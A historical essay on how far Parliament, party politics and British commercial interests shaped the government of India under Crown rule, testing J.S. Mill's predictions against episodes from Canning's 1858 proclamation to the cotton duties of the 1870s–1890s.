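Ministers could also make large decisions without Parliament. In December 1911, George V announced in Delhi that the capital would move there and that the unpopular 1905 partition of the province of Bengal would be reversed. Parliament learned of both decisions only afterwards. Crewe argued that these were administrative matters which did not need Parliament's approval. The original partition had not gone before Parliament either.

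Parliament reacted very differently to a military disaster. In 1916 Ottoman forces captured a British and Indian army at Kut, in Mesopotamia, after a campaign run at first from India. A commission of inquiry criticised the India Office, both Houses debated its report in July 1917, and Austen Chamberlain resigned as Secretary of State, taking responsibility for a campaign that had begun under his predecessor. In his speech attacking the India Office's red tape, Montagu also claimed that the Office's whole system was designed to prevent the House from controlling it.

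In the Government of India's *Report on Indian Constitutional Reforms* (1918), generally known as the Montagu–Chelmsford Report, Montagu and the viceroy, Lord Chelmsford, found Parliament's interest in India neither well informed nor well sustained, according to the *Cambridge History*'s summary. They thought Parliament should have found a substitute for the inquiries that used to precede each renewal of the Company's charter, and they largely blamed its failure to do so for Britain's lack of "a policy of continuous advance" as Indian nationalism grew. Dodwell adds that they did not think parliamentary control was real.

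This was partly self-serving, since two men in charge of Indian policy were blaming somebody else for its failures. Ministers could have proposed an inquiry at any time. Sir Henry Maine had argued against periodic inquiries in his memorandum of 1880, saying that no European country would think it safe to throw all its institutions "into the crucible every twenty years". He thought the old inquiries had done little harm because few Indians heard about them, but that the telegraph and the Suez Canal had changed that. Maine was right that an inquiry would encourage agitation, but his argument also meant that Parliament should stop examining Indian government just when more Indians could follow its inquiries and contribute to them. Morley later considered reviving the inquiries and decided not to.

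Maine proposed a standing joint committee of both Houses, which would gradually train a group of members in Indian finance. According to The Spectator (1918), the report of 1918 asked for a similar select committee on Indian affairs, and for Parliament to pay the Secretary of State's salary from British revenue and vote it each year. The Act of 1919 moved the salary to British funds, and a joint committee on Indian affairs soon followed. The Act also provided for a commission to review the new constitution after ten years, which restored a fixed date for inquiry after a gap of more than sixty years. But the same Act began to transfer some of Parliament's authority to legislatures in India.

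### Meddling or inattention?

Parliament paid little attention to India except during short campaigns, and it meddled very little. London did interfere more in Indian administration as communications improved, but the interference came from ministers such as Morley. In 1904 Curzon, by then viceroy, asked the British public not to trouble his government with "an excessive display of parliamentary affection", although Parliament was unlikely to interfere much.

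Mill had expected Parliament to ignore India most of the time. In chapter 18 of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he also partly anticipated the campaigns. The opium campaigners somewhat resembled the well-meaning people whose demand for Bible lessons in Indian schools had worried him, while Fawcett and Naoroji were closer to the one or two knowledgeable critics he thought a minister might have to face. They got facts and official opinions into print and made ministers give reasons, but they seldom changed a decision.

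Mill wrongly assumed that a few good speakers could frighten a minister into giving way. In 1893 such speakers beat the government in a vote, and it still did what its officials advised. Ministers had much more to fear from members whose constituents had money at stake, as in the disputes over the cotton duties. Few of Naoroji's voters in Finsbury would have changed their vote over where Indians sat an examination.

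## Did India become a British party question?

British party politics seldom decided Indian policy. It influenced the most senior appointments but had little effect on the civil service that governed the country day to day. Mill's forecast about party politics was therefore wrong for most of Crown rule. It came closest to being right in 1876–80, when a war in Afghanistan helped bring down a government and its viceroy, and in 1929–35, when Winston Churchill fought his own party's leaders over Indian self-government.

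### Canning's proclamation and Ellenborough's rebuke

Mill took his own example from the spring of 1858. In March, as British troops closed in on Lucknow, the capital of Awadh (Oudh), Lord Canning drafted a proclamation confiscating nearly all the land rights in the province. Sir James Outram, the chief commissioner there, protested. According to The Spectator of 22 May, he warned of a long guerrilla war that would kill thousands of Europeans. Canning added a promise to treat landholders generously if they submitted quickly, but he kept the confiscation.

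The draft reached London on 12 April, seven weeks after Lord Palmerston's Liberal government had fallen. Lord Ellenborough, the new Conservative President of the Board of Control, thought the confiscation unjust and wrote Canning a scathing rebuke. He sent it through the Secret Committee, which let him bypass the Court of Directors. A few days later the directors, who had not seen his despatch, wrote their own instructions on how to treat the Awadh rebels. Mill thought these contained all of Ellenborough's humane principles without his insults.

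The change of government had already disrupted communication with Canning. He had written privately about the proclamation to Vernon Smith, Ellenborough's predecessor, who was out of office by the time the letters arrived and did not pass them on. According to Hansard, Palmerston told the Commons that he had seen nothing in them important enough to mention to the new minister. Disraeli, for the government, said ministers first learned that Canning intended to send an explanation when Lord Lansdowne mentioned it in Parliament. Private letters helped a minister and a governor-general of the same party work together, but in 1858 the new minister knew less than his opponents because the letters had gone to his predecessor.

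Early in May John Bright asked for the despatch in the Commons, and the government released it. According to Hansard, Lord Granville complained in the Lords that it had been in the hands of members of the Reform Club, a Liberal club, for some time. Ellenborough defended his opinion of the confiscation. According to The Spectator, Lord Grey replied that he would not judge Canning's policy but objected to ministers censuring him in public. Ellenborough took the blame and resigned within days.

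The Opposition carried on without him. In the Lords, Lord Shaftesbury's motion against publishing the despatch failed by 158 votes to 167, according to The Spectator. In the Commons, Edward Cardwell moved to condemn the government for undermining Canning, without giving an opinion on the confiscation. Lord Derby's government had no majority, so if it lost the vote it would have had to resign or call a general election. In Hansard's *Adjourned Debate Second Night*, one member said they were fighting for "the government of this country" and not for the happiness of India.

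On 21 May Clay, a Liberal member who thought Canning was right, asked Cardwell to withdraw his motion. He said many Conservatives agreed with Canning but would vote for their own government, and some Liberals would also vote for it because they did not want it to fall. People in India, he said, would still take the result as a verdict on Canning's policy. That morning members had received papers containing Outram's protest, which made the proclamation harder for Liberals to defend. Cardwell withdrew the motion without a vote, as Hansard records. The Spectator concluded that the proclamation and the despatch had been "a feigned issue", and that the real question had been who should govern England.

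Mill said much the same in a pamphlet, estimating that half of the discussion and the whole of the result had depended on whether members wanted Derby's government to continue. He was right about the debate, but it happened under the system he was defending. Parliament kept the minister's power over secret orders in 1858, so a later minister could have repeated Ellenborough's mistake, but the transfer to the Crown did not create that danger.

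The parties also genuinely disagreed about India. *British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt* (2016) finds that Conservatives' respect for local custom and long-established rights led them to blame the revolt on British exploitation and westernisation. They had particular doubts about the Company's annexation of Awadh in 1856. Ellenborough's objection to confiscating the property of a whole people fits those beliefs, so it was not simply an attempt to hurt a Liberal governor-general. Canning stayed in office and eventually restored most of the large landholders to their estates.

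### The agreement between the front benches

Canning got on much better with Lord Stanley, who replaced Ellenborough. *Lord Stanley and the Indian Administration*, an article in the London weekly The Leader, said in June 1859 that opponents had hoped to turn differences between the two men into a party quarrel, and that "the discretion and honest co-operation of both" had prevented it. The article was a farewell tribute to Stanley in a paper that liked his encouragement of British settlement in India, so it is hardly neutral. But Canning did serve under Stanley, a Conservative, until the government fell, and then under a Liberal minister.

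Over the next decade this cooperation became a convention. A viceroy appointed by one party normally stayed on when the other took office, an incoming minister kept most of his predecessor's decisions, and opposition leaders rarely tried to defeat a government over India. Disraeli chose Lord Mayo, a Conservative minister, as viceroy shortly before losing the election of 1868. Gladstone could have cancelled the appointment before Mayo took over, but he let it stand. In 1906 John Morley told the Commons that the partition of Bengal was a settled fact, although a Conservative government had approved it and many of his own Liberals disliked it. When the Commons voted in 1893 to hold civil service examinations in India, backbenchers defeated both front benches.

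Party leaders had practical reasons to cooperate. They expected to hold office again and to rely on the same officials. Few British voters cared enough about India to reward an opposition for attacking the government over it, as the thin attendance at Indian debates suggests. Current and former ministers also feared that an open quarrel in London would encourage resistance in India. Mill had made the same argument in 1858, when he complained that the Canning debate had encouraged malcontents to hope they could "make or find a party in Parliament".

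The convention was a serious obstacle for Indians who wanted reform. They could win over individual members, but neither party's leaders had much reason to take up their cause. Mill treated party influence as a danger to good government but did not consider that agreement between the parties might also endanger it by letting a shared mistake go unchallenged.

Agreement among the British parties could exclude Indians. In 1919 Parliament had promised a commission to review the new constitution after ten years. Lord Birkenhead, the Conservative Secretary of State, appointed it two years early, in 1927, because he did not want to risk a Labour government choosing the members. He still gave seats to all three British parties, but he gave none to Indians, and most Indian politicians boycotted the commission.

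### The Afghan war and the election of 1880

The convention broke down under Disraeli's second government. In 1876 his Royal Titles Act allowed Queen Victoria to become Empress of India. The Liberals opposed it, mainly because they thought "Empress" an un-English title. The argument was bitter, but it had little to do with how Britain governed India.

Afghanistan was a much more serious matter. It lay between India and the Central Asian territories that Russia was conquering. Liberal governments had followed the advice of Lord Lawrence, the former viceroy, and kept British agents and troops out of the country. Disraeli's government wanted agents there to watch the Russians. Lord Northbrook, the Liberal viceroy, disagreed and resigned in 1876, and Disraeli sent Lord Lytton to carry out the policy.

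Lytton negotiated with the Afghan ruler, Sher Ali, until talks failed in 1877. He then wrote that Britain should aim at the "gradual disintegration and weakening" of Afghan power. In 1878 Sher Ali received a Russian mission and turned back a British one, and in November British forces invaded. The Liberals tried to censure the government in December and lost heavily. The war seemed over by the following summer, but in September 1879 Afghan soldiers killed the British envoy in Kabul and the fighting resumed.

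Gladstone had retired as Liberal leader in 1875. In November 1879 he began campaigning for the Scottish seat of Midlothian at huge public meetings, and he made the Afghan war one of his main charges against the government. He told one audience that the lives of Afghan villagers were as sacred as their own. Better communications helped make this possible. Dodwell observes that the telegraph brought Indian news to England "while still fresh and warm" and carried public criticism back to India soon enough to matter. Voters in 1879 could follow a war on the Indian frontier in their newspapers, whereas in 1858 Parliament had argued about a draft several weeks old without knowing whether Canning had issued it.

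The Liberals won the election in April 1880. Afghanistan was only one of the issues, alongside a trade depression and Disraeli's policy towards Turkey, but it was the one that mattered for the viceroy, Lord Lytton. He offered Disraeli his resignation before the election was over. On 7 April he explained to Lord Cranbrook that negotiations in Kabul could not wait, and that a viceroy "notoriously destitute of the confidence" of ministers could not conduct them. Banglapedia's *Lytton, Lord Edward Robert* places his resignation later, when Gladstone returned to power, and lists the war, the famine and the press law among the reasons for the criticism he faced.

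Two weeks later Lytton had changed his mind and offered to stay until the autumn, provided the new government did not ask him to carry out measures he could not accept. Before his letter reached London, the government told him that his successor, Lord Ripon, would leave for India at once. Lytton telegraphed Lord Hartington, the new Secretary of State, to protest at this "indecent haste". The cabinet decided that he "should be left to do mischief for as short a time as possible". Ripon sailed in May and took over at Simla, the summer capital, on 8 June.

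Ripon reversed much of Lytton's policy. He withdrew British troops from Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, in 1881, although the House of Lords voted to keep the city. In 1882 he repealed the Vernacular Press Act. But he changed less than the election speeches had promised. He recognised a new Afghan ruler, Abdur Rahman, after negotiations that Lytton's government had begun, and he kept Britain's control over Afghanistan's foreign relations, which had been one of the main aims of the war.

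The events of 1876–80 are the best evidence for Mill's forecast, because a British election changed the viceroy and a major Indian policy together. The Afghan ruler Sher Ali had dealt with a Liberal viceroy who would not fully promise him protection, and then with a Conservative one who demanded that he accept British agents in his country. No Afghan ruler could be sure what Britain would want after its next election, which is the sort of instability Mill had feared.

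The episode fits his explanation less well, since he expected parties to attack over India mainly to injure a minister. Gladstone wanted to defeat Disraeli, but the parties also disagreed about Afghanistan itself, and so did men with long careers in India. Lawrence opposed an advance, while Sir Henry Rawlinson, a member of the Council of India, had argued for one. The election brought in a government that wanted to end the war, so in this case party conflict corrected an expensive policy that the Council, the official check, had failed to stop.

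### Viceroys and changes of government

Lytton was the only viceroy who left because the government changed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *British Policy under the Raj* (2016) lists prime ministers beside viceroys for the early decades, and the same comparison can easily be extended to 1947. Not counting the formation and breakup of coalitions, one party replaced another in government fifteen times after August 1858. The serving viceroy stayed on thirteen times. The exceptions were in 1868, when Lawrence's term was ending anyway and Mayo replaced him as planned, and in 1880, when Lytton left.

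Several other viceroys served for less than the usual five years, and party politics had something to do with two or three of these cases:

| Viceroy | In office | Why he left early |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Elgin (8th Earl) | 1862–63 | Died in India |
| Lord Mayo | 1869–72 | A convict murdered him |
| Lord Northbrook | 1872–76 | Resigned after disagreements with a Conservative Secretary of State |
| Lord Lytton | 1876–80 | Resigned when his party lost the election |
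| Lord Ripon | 1880–84 | Left about six months early, probably so that a Liberal government could choose his successor |
| Lord Dufferin | 1884–88 | Asked to come home |
| Lord Wavell | 1943–47 | A Labour government dismissed him |

Northbrook and Wavell are the doubtful cases. Northbrook stayed for two years under the Conservatives and Wavell for nineteen months under Labour, and both left after disagreeing with the new government about policy, not simply because the party in power had changed. A viceroy could also fall out with his own party's government. Lord Curzon resigned in 1905, during an extended term, because the government supported Lord Kitchener, the commander-in-chief, against him.

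Some viceroys worked well with governments of the opposing party. Dufferin, a Liberal, served through three changes of government in fourteen months. Lord Elgin, whose father had also been viceroy, was another Liberal. In 1895 he wanted to keep troops in Chitral, a small state on the north-western frontier, but the Liberal cabinet decided to withdraw them. The Conservatives took office that summer and reversed the decision. Policy had changed with the government, as it had in 1880, but this time the viceroy stayed.

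### Party rewards and the civil service

Governments did use the most senior posts to reward political friends. The governors of Madras and Bombay usually came from Britain, and many had been party politicians. William Adam, the Liberal chief whip, organised his party's 1880 election victory and became governor of Madras that year. Sir Leslie Wilson, the Conservative chief whip, became governor of Bombay in 1923. Neither had made a career in Indian administration, and Mill would have recognised both appointments as the kind he had warned against.

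Even these posts did not change hands with every election. Sir James Fergusson, a former Conservative minister, took office as governor of Bombay in April 1880, just as his party lost power, and stayed until 1885. Gladstone's government left him in charge of this large province, although it replaced Lytton at once because he was responsible for the Afghan war.

Parliament made party appointments difficult below the rank of governor. Lieutenant-governors, who ran provinces such as Bengal and the Punjab, needed at least ten years' service in India. In 1861, a few months after Mill warned about "Scotch cousins and adventurers", Parliament reserved a long list of senior posts for members of the civil service, who had entered by competitive examination. The authorities in India could appoint an outsider to one of these posts only for special reasons, and the appointment lapsed unless the Secretary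 of State and a majority of the Council of India approved it within twelve months.

Mill's fear that viceroys would favour well-connected young men within the service is harder to test. Some of this probably happened, but it would have been favouritism by class or acquaintance, which a Liberal viceroy could practise as easily as a Conservative one. The examination in London was a much greater barrier to Indians than to well-connected Englishmen.

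The Leader thought Stanley had set a good example from the start. It praised his "utter disregard of family or party considerations" and named Lawrence, Rawlinson, Sir Charles Trevelyan and Sir Proby Cautley among the men he had chosen. All four had served in India. Stanley made Trevelyan governor of Madras, and Trevelyan's case soon tested the impartiality of Stanley's successor, Sir Charles Wood. Wood recalled Trevelyan in 1860 for publicly attacking the Government of India's new taxes, but later sent him back to take charge of India's finances.

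### Churchill against his own party

In October 1929 Lord Irwin, the viceroy, declared that India's constitutional progress should lead to dominion status, the self-governing position that Canada and Australia already had. The parties worked together on this. Irwin was a Conservative serving under a Labour government, and Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, supported the declaration. According to the International Churchill Society (2017), nearly everyone else in the party accepted limited self-government for India, and only a few "diehard" Conservatives agreed with Churchill that it would lead to bloodshed.

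This probably understates the opposition among ordinary party members. Churchill left the Conservative front bench over India in January 1931 and spent the next four years trying to change the party's policy. He failed at a large party meeting in 1933 (International Churchill Society, 2015). But at the annual conference in October 1934, the leadership won by only 543 votes to 520. In December, ministers put their case to a larger party council, and the leadership won by 1,102 to 390.

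Lancashire was especially divided. Fleming, a historian of Conservatism there, finds that most of the county's Conservative MPs favoured the government's plan of 1933, while the main regional party association had serious reservations. Ministers and diehards both tried to win over the county's Conservatives. In 1934 Churchill accused Sir Samuel Hoare, the Secretary of State, and Lord Derby, a powerful Lancashire Conservative, of improperly influencing evidence to the parliamentary committee on Indian reform. The Committee of Privileges unanimously cleared them. Labour and Liberal politicians welcomed its report, and Churchill lost support among Conservatives. The International Churchill Society, which promotes interest in Churchill, thinks that later evidence has proved him right but that he handled the affair badly.

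The government's bill passed its second reading in February 1935, after four days of debate. A Press Association telegram, *Read Second Time*, reported that the House had first rejected a Labour amendment by 404 votes to 133. Labour objected that the bill did not recognise India's right to dominion status or give workers and peasants the vote. But about 80 of the 133 who voted for the amendment were Conservatives, including Churchill, who thought the bill gave Indians too much. Hoare had to answer what he called "the two oppositions", which both told him that nobody in India wanted the bill or would work it, according to Hansard's *Government of India Bill*.

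The Spectator reported that by April, after two months of debate, Churchill had not won "a single recruit". The bill passed its third reading in June by 386 votes to 122. When he made his last speeches against it that summer, hardly a dozen of his supporters came to listen. The Spectator called him "decisively beaten", but noted that the controversy had been at the centre of British politics for nearly seven years.

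Churchill probably influenced the contents of the Act more than the vote. The Act did not mention dominion status, although Irwin had publicly promised it and Labour had asked for it. It also gave the viceroy and the governors wide emergency powers. Hoare had his own reasons for caution, so Churchill was not solely responsible, but ministers who had nearly been defeated at a party conference had good reason to avoid looking generous. In Hansard's *Government of India Bill*, the Labour MP Major Milner called Churchill and his friends "the greatest allies of the Government" because Hoare could spend his time answering the unreal dangers they had raised.

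The long argument may also have damaged the Act's plan for an all-India federation. The federation could begin only when enough Indian princes agreed to join, and the diehards encouraged the princes' doubts. The princes were still negotiating when war broke out in 1939, and the federation was never formed. The provincial part of the Act did work for a time. The Indian National Congress, which had denounced the Act, won elections in most provinces in 1937 and formed governments, so both groups of Hoare's opponents were partly wrong.

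Mill expected one party to use India against the other. In the 1930s, however, the main struggle was inside the Conservative party, whose leaders relied on general agreement with Labour and the Liberals that India should have more self-government. Churchill's motives were mixed. He believed in British rule, but he was also out of office and at odds with Baldwin, whose leadership would have been weakened by a defeat on India policy.

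### Party conflict and the largest decisions

The two main disputes lasted about ten of the 89 years of Crown rule. They concerned a war and a new constitution, among the largest Indian questions of the period. Large decisions did not always divide the parties, however. In 1917 a coalition government promised India gradual progress towards responsible government, and Parliament passed the Act of 1919 with little party conflict. Neither party made the decision to move the capital to Delhi a major issue.

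The last and largest decision, to leave India, did cause a brief party dispute. In February 1947 Clement Attlee's Labour government announced that Britain would leave by June 1948 and that Lord Mountbatten would replace Wavell as viceroy. The Conservatives voted against the timetable in March. In July they let the Indian Independence Bill through the Commons without a vote, after the main Indian parties had accepted partition and agreed that both new countries would begin as dominions.

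Party conflict over India was therefore rare, but more likely when British politicians linked India to Britain's position in the world. In 1879 they argued about Russia and the morality of Disraeli's foreign policy, and in the 1930s about whether Britain would remain a great imperial power. Famine, taxation and land rights affected far more Indians, but no British government fell over them.

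## Did British manufacturers and settlers get their way through the minister?

British cotton manufacturers largely got their way over India's import duties between 1879 and 1917. In the 1870s ministers mostly agreed with them anyway, but in the 1890s they gave way to pressure. British settlers had less success in London. They won their greatest victory, the weakening of the Ilbert Bill in 1883–84, mainly by alarming the viceroy in Calcutta. Mill described the pressure better than he predicted who would apply it, since he had thought the settlers the chief danger and had not mentioned the manufacturers.

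### What Lancashire wanted

India was the largest foreign market for Lancashire's cotton mills. According to Hansard, a mill-owning MP told the Commons in 1877 that the industry employed about 500,000 people, supported two million, and sent India a fifth of its exports. The Government of India taxed these goods for revenue. It had raised its usual import duty from 5 to 10 per cent after the rebellion of 1857, then cut the duty on cotton cloth back to 5 per cent in 1861. In 1875–76 the duties on cotton goods yielded £872,146, almost half of what India collected on imports other than salt.

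| From | Duty on British cotton cloth | Tax on Indian mill goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 5% | None |
| March 1878 | 5%, with some coarse cloth free | None |
| March 1879 | 5%, with all but the finer cloth free | None |
| March 1882 | None | None |
| December 1894 | 5% | 5% on the finer yarns |
| February 1896 | 3.5% | 3.5% on all mill cloth |
| March 1917 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| March 1921 | 11% | 3.5% |
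| December 1925 | 11% | None |

Lancashire's manufacturers complained that customs officers charged the duty on official values fixed in 1871. Market prices had since fallen well below those values, so the true rate was higher than 5 per cent. Their more serious complaint was that the new steam mills around Bombay paid no duty. One speaker in 1877 said the Bombay Presidency had 11 cotton factories in 1871 and 41 in 1875.

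Lancashire's trade with India was still growing, however. According to Singh, India's imports of cotton cloth and yarn rose from £11 million in 1859–60 to nearly £18 million in 1874–75. Indian mills competed with Lancashire for only part of the market, because they mostly made coarse cloth and Lancashire did best in finer cloth. Lord Halifax, formerly Sir Charles Wood, blamed some of Manchester's difficulties on its own manufacturers. He told the Lords that they were bulking out cheap cloth with gypsum, and that Indians naturally preferred cloth with more cotton in it.

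### Salisbury against Northbrook

Lord Salisbury became Secretary of State in February 1874 and soon told Lancashire deputations that he disliked the duty. On 15 July 1875 he sent the viceroy, Lord Northbrook, a despatch supporting Manchester's petition against it. Before it arrived, Northbrook's government passed a new Tariff Act on 5 August. The Act made four main changes:

- It cut the general import duty from 7.5 to 5 per cent.
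- It abolished most export duties.
- It kept the 5 per cent duty on cotton cloth but lowered the official values, at a cost of £88,000 a year.
- It put 5 per cent on imported long-staple raw cotton, which Bombay's mills needed if they were to spin finer yarn in competition with Lancashire.

Northbrook was a free trader, but he thought India could not afford full free trade. Salisbury was furious that Northbrook had acted without London's agreement. The Council of India made Salisbury tone down his first telegram because its members had not yet seen the papers. Salisbury then sent Sir Louis Mallet, the permanent under-secretary, to India to find a common position. Sir Erskine Perry, a member of the Council, recorded his dissent from any interference by London in Indian taxation.

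But most of the Council shared Salisbury's view of the duty itself. On 19 October the members resolved unanimously that it must be repealed over a fixed number of years, without damaging India's finances. In his despatch of 11 November, Salisbury told Northbrook that protecting the Indian treasury was of "paramount importance", but that repeal should not wait indefinitely and India should provide for it within a fixed number of years.

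Halifax attacked the despatch in the Lords in March 1876. According to Hansard, he read it as an order to repeal the duty even without a surplus, which would force India to find a new tax. The duty raised £800,000 a year from 200 million people, or just under a penny each, which he considered hardly oppressive. He also quoted Samuel Laing, a former finance minister in India, who had told a Manchester committee that any Secretary of State who sent such an order "would deserve to be impeached".

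Salisbury replied that he had never suggested a new tax and had warned Northbrook against running a deficit. He gave three reasons for repeal:

1. The duty raised the price of clothing for poor Indians in order to protect Bombay mill-owners.
2. British diplomats could not persuade other countries to adopt free trade while British India taxed British goods.
3. If Indian industry grew up behind a tariff, British manufacturers in India and Britain would quarrel, and a divided ruling race would be dangerous.

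Salisbury called the duty "more an Indian than a Lancashire question". Halifax had already quoted Salisbury's July despatch against him. In it, Salisbury said he did not believe the duty shut out English goods and so raised prices. Salisbury complained that Halifax had left out another passage objecting to the duty because it impeded imports of a necessity and tended to protect Indian manufacturers.

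Northbrook had resigned before the November despatch reached him. The Spectator's *Lord Salisbury's New Policy* reported that people in India fully believed he resigned over the tariff dispute, but he and Salisbury also disagreed about Afghanistan.

### Repeal by stages

Lord Lytton, who replaced Northbrook as viceroy in April 1876, was even keener on repeal than Salisbury. Singh records that in May 1877 Lytton privately sought parliamentary pressure, suggesting to the under-secretary, Lord George Hamilton, that the Commons pass a motion against the duties to strengthen his hand.

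Hugh Birley, a Manchester MP, moved on 10 July that India should repeal the duties "without delay". According to Hansard, another Lancashire speaker warned that members who did not yet see the question's importance would see it at the next general election. Sir George Campbell, a former lieutenant-governor of Bengal, said the government had already gained great popularity in Lancashire by promising repeal, and noted that the Opposition's leaders had stayed away. Henry Fawcett said that nobody had quoted any Indian opinion in favour of the motion and that the salt tax did far more harm.

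Hamilton added the words "so soon as the financial condition of India will permit". Fawcett was satisfied because a future minister could interpret them as he liked. The House agreed to the motion without a vote, but famine in southern India and a fall in the value of silver then delayed any change.

In March 1878 Lytton's government removed the duty from some of the coarser kinds of imported cloth, which competed most directly with Indian mills. A year later it exempted all cloth that contained no yarn finer than count 30 (a higher count means a finer yarn). The second cut would cost the government about £192,000 a year, when India already had a deficit and was paying for a war in Afghanistan.

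Lytton and Lord Cranbrook, by then Secretary of State, made this cut with little regard for either of their councils:

1. Lytton telegraphed to ask whether Cranbrook would support him. The Spectator of 17 May 1879 complained that he had sought permission from Cranbrook alone.
2. In March Lytton overruled most of his own council. The law allowed this only when a measure essentially affected the safety, tranquillity or interests of British India, and Hansard records Campbell asking whether a cut in cotton duties qualified.
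3. On 4 April the Commons passed a resolution welcoming the cut as a step towards complete abolition.
4. On 1 May Edward Stanhope, the under-secretary, told the Commons that the government had known of the cut and approved it. According to Hansard, Campbell at once gave notice of a motion that ministers had broken the Act of 1858 by not consulting the Council of India.
5. On 15 July the Council of India finally voted. Seven members opposed the cut, including Perry, Sir William Muir and Sir Henry Norman, and six supported it, including Sir Henry Maine and Richard Strachey. Cranbrook made the votes equal with his own and then won with his casting vote.

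By July the cut had been in force for four months and the Commons had approved it. Even if the cut's opponents on the Council had won the vote, they could have done little more than embarrass Cranbrook. They argued that the government was giving up revenue while imposing new taxes on land.

Lancashire soon began making cloth that just qualified as duty-free under the new rule, and the remaining duty brought in less than officials had expected. In 1881 Lord Hartington, the Liberal who replaced Cranbrook, wanted to abolish it, but the viceroy, Lord Ripon, asked him to wait. Ripon had no economic objection, but he wrote that perhaps nothing in recent years had caused more resentment among educated Indians than Lytton's conduct over the duties.

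Ripon got a year's delay. In March 1882, with a surplus of nearly £1.6 million, his government abolished the cotton duties and almost all of India's other import duties. It cut the salt tax in the same budget. Muir was the only member of the Council of India who dissented.

### The duties return

India collected its revenue in silver rupees but owed large sums in London in gold, so as silver lost value it needed more rupees each year to pay them. In March 1894 the Government of India therefore restored a 5 per cent duty on nearly all imports. Lord Kimberley, the Liberal Secretary of State, made it exempt cotton goods, which would have brought in the most revenue.

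The whole Council of India opposed Kimberley. Sir Alexander Arbuthnot pointed out that India would have to suspend its fund for famine relief and still run a deficit. Sir Alfred Lyall thought the cotton duty had been the most productive and least burdensome of all the import duties. Kimberley told the viceroy, Lord Elgin, that it was one thing to say "you will disregard opponents" and another to be able to overcome them, probably meaning opponents in the Commons. He complained that his Council looked at only one side of the question.

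British residents and Indians protested together in Calcutta. According to the proceedings of the Indian Legislative Council, the merchant Patrick Playfair recorded a dissent from the committee's report on the new tariff. By the end of May Kimberley's successor, Sir Henry Fowler, had offered a compromise. India could tax British cotton if it had to, provided the tax did not protect Indian goods. It could meet this condition either by exempting British goods that competed with Indian ones or by taxing the Indian goods equally. Fowler's council divided evenly, and he carried the compromise with his casting vote.

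In December India imposed a 5 per cent duty on imported cotton cloth and yarn, and the same duty on Indian mill yarn finer than count 20. Sir James Westland, the finance member, told the Indian Legislative Council that the British government had set the condition "following the instructions of the House of Commons". Playfair later recalled that the evidence had convinced many members they could safely tax only yarn finer than count 24. They chose count 20 to give Lancashire nothing to complain about.

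Lancashire's manufacturers still complained that they paid duty on the value of finished cloth, while Indian mills paid only on the yarn. They also thought Indian cloth just below the limit would replace theirs. In February 1895 Sir Henry James, a Lancashire MP, attacked the new duties in the Commons. Fowler told the House that every member was a member for India, and James lost by 304 votes to 109. Fowler had faced the kind of hostile debate that Mill thought a minister would do anything to avoid, but the tariff he was defending already met Lancashire's main demand.

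The Conservatives won the general election that summer, and Hamilton became Secretary of State. He told Elgin in August that he was in a dilemma, and that the pressure in Britain was too intense to ignore. In February 1896 India accordingly changed the tariff again:

- It cut the duty on imported cotton cloth from 5 to 3.5 per cent.
- It removed the duty on imported yarn and the tax on Indian yarn.
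- It put a tax of 3.5 per cent on all cloth from Indian mills, including the coarse cloth that earlier governments had never taxed.

Hamilton argued that only equal treatment would end the quarrel between the two industries. This time just two members of the Council of India dissented. One of them, Sir James Peile, thought it unjustifiable to tax Indian mill cloth so that Manchester could compete more easily.

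### How much revenue India lost

India collected no duty on British cotton for twelve years and nine months, from March 1882 to December 1894. If the duty had kept yielding as much as it did in 1875–76, the lost revenue would have been about £11 million. Including the 1879 cut brings the loss to nearly £12 million. The 1896 changes cost at least another £270,000 a year at 1874–75 import values, or between £5 million and £6 million by 1917, less the revenue from the wider tax on Indian cloth.

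These figures are rough and are given in the conventional pounds of the Indian accounts, each worth ten rupees. They are probably too low for the later years, because the trade kept growing. The loss in 1882 was less than 2 per cent of India's annual revenue, but it was more than the government could easily replace.

The treasury lost revenue, but Indians who bought imported cloth presumably paid less for it. Whether the country lost overall depended largely on how the government made up the revenue. In 1882 it had a surplus and could afford the change. In 1879 it was raising money from landholders and peasants, and in 1894 it stopped putting money aside for famines. Its tax on Indian mill cloth from 1896 is the hardest to defend, because it made coarse cloth more expensive for poor buyers to settle a complaint from Lancashire.

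### Votes or free trade?

Historians have disagreed about why ministers did this. Klein, in *English Free Traders and Indian Tariffs, 1874–96* (1971), describes a tradition in which the tariff was the standard example of Manchester using the empire for its own profit. Others argue that ministers believed in free trade and would have removed the duties unprompted. Many Victorian reformers thought free trade would help India. The India Forum's *What Donald Trump has in Common with Colonial-Era Indian Thinkers* points out that some of free trade's greatest champions, including Richard Cobden and John Bright, also wanted political reform there. The American economist Henry Carey, however, complained in the 1850s that the freedom was "all on one side".

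Both motives would have led a minister to oppose a duty that protected Indian mills. To tell them apart, one has to look at cases where they would have led him to different decisions:

| Test | If ministers followed free trade | If ministers followed Lancashire | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of other British goods | The same as cotton | Worse than cotton | The same in 1882, worse in 1894 and after 1896 |
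| A revenue duty matched by an equal tax on Indian goods | Acceptable | Acceptable only as a last resort | Kimberley exempted cotton altogether before Fowler allowed this |
| A duty that would have hurt Bombay and helped Lancashire | Unacceptable | Welcome | Salisbury rejected the duty on raw cotton in 1875, but said Manchester did not want it |
| Private letters | Mention principle | Mention pressure | Mostly principle before 1882, mostly pressure in 1894–95 |

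The evidence for the 1870s and early 1880s suggests that officials cut the duties mainly out of conviction and partly out of electoral interest. Lytton wanted repeal so much that he arranged his own parliamentary pressure. Maine and Strachey, who had no constituents, agreed with him. In 1882 ministers let India abolish the duties on metals and woollens, although those industries had lobbied much less. Electoral interest probably affected the timing more than the decision itself. Cranbrook approved the cut of 1879 during a war and a deficit, when India could not afford it by the government's own standards, and a general election was due within two years.

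Free trade cannot explain ministers' cotton policy in the 1890s. From 1896 British cotton cloth was taxed at 3.5 per cent, while most other imports were taxed at 5. An equal tax on Indian cloth would have removed any protection at either rate, so the lower rate was a favour to the British cotton industry. Hamilton's letters indicate that he gave way to a British group, and he did so despite recorded objections. This comes close to meeting the test for Mill's prediction about British interests.

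Singh concludes that the Council's opposition was useless once the cabinet and Parliament had made up their minds, and that British vested interests made sure they did. This is fair for 1894 but less so for the earlier period, when most of the Council wanted the duties to end and objected mainly to the timing.

Mill might not have sided with Bombay. He was a free trader, although he allowed in his *Principles of Political Economy* that a young country might protect a new industry for a time. It is also unclear whether protection would have helped Indians much. Dodwell thinks that free trade slowed the growth of an Indian industrial class, but that early protection would mostly have attracted foreign capital.

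### How London gave up the tariff

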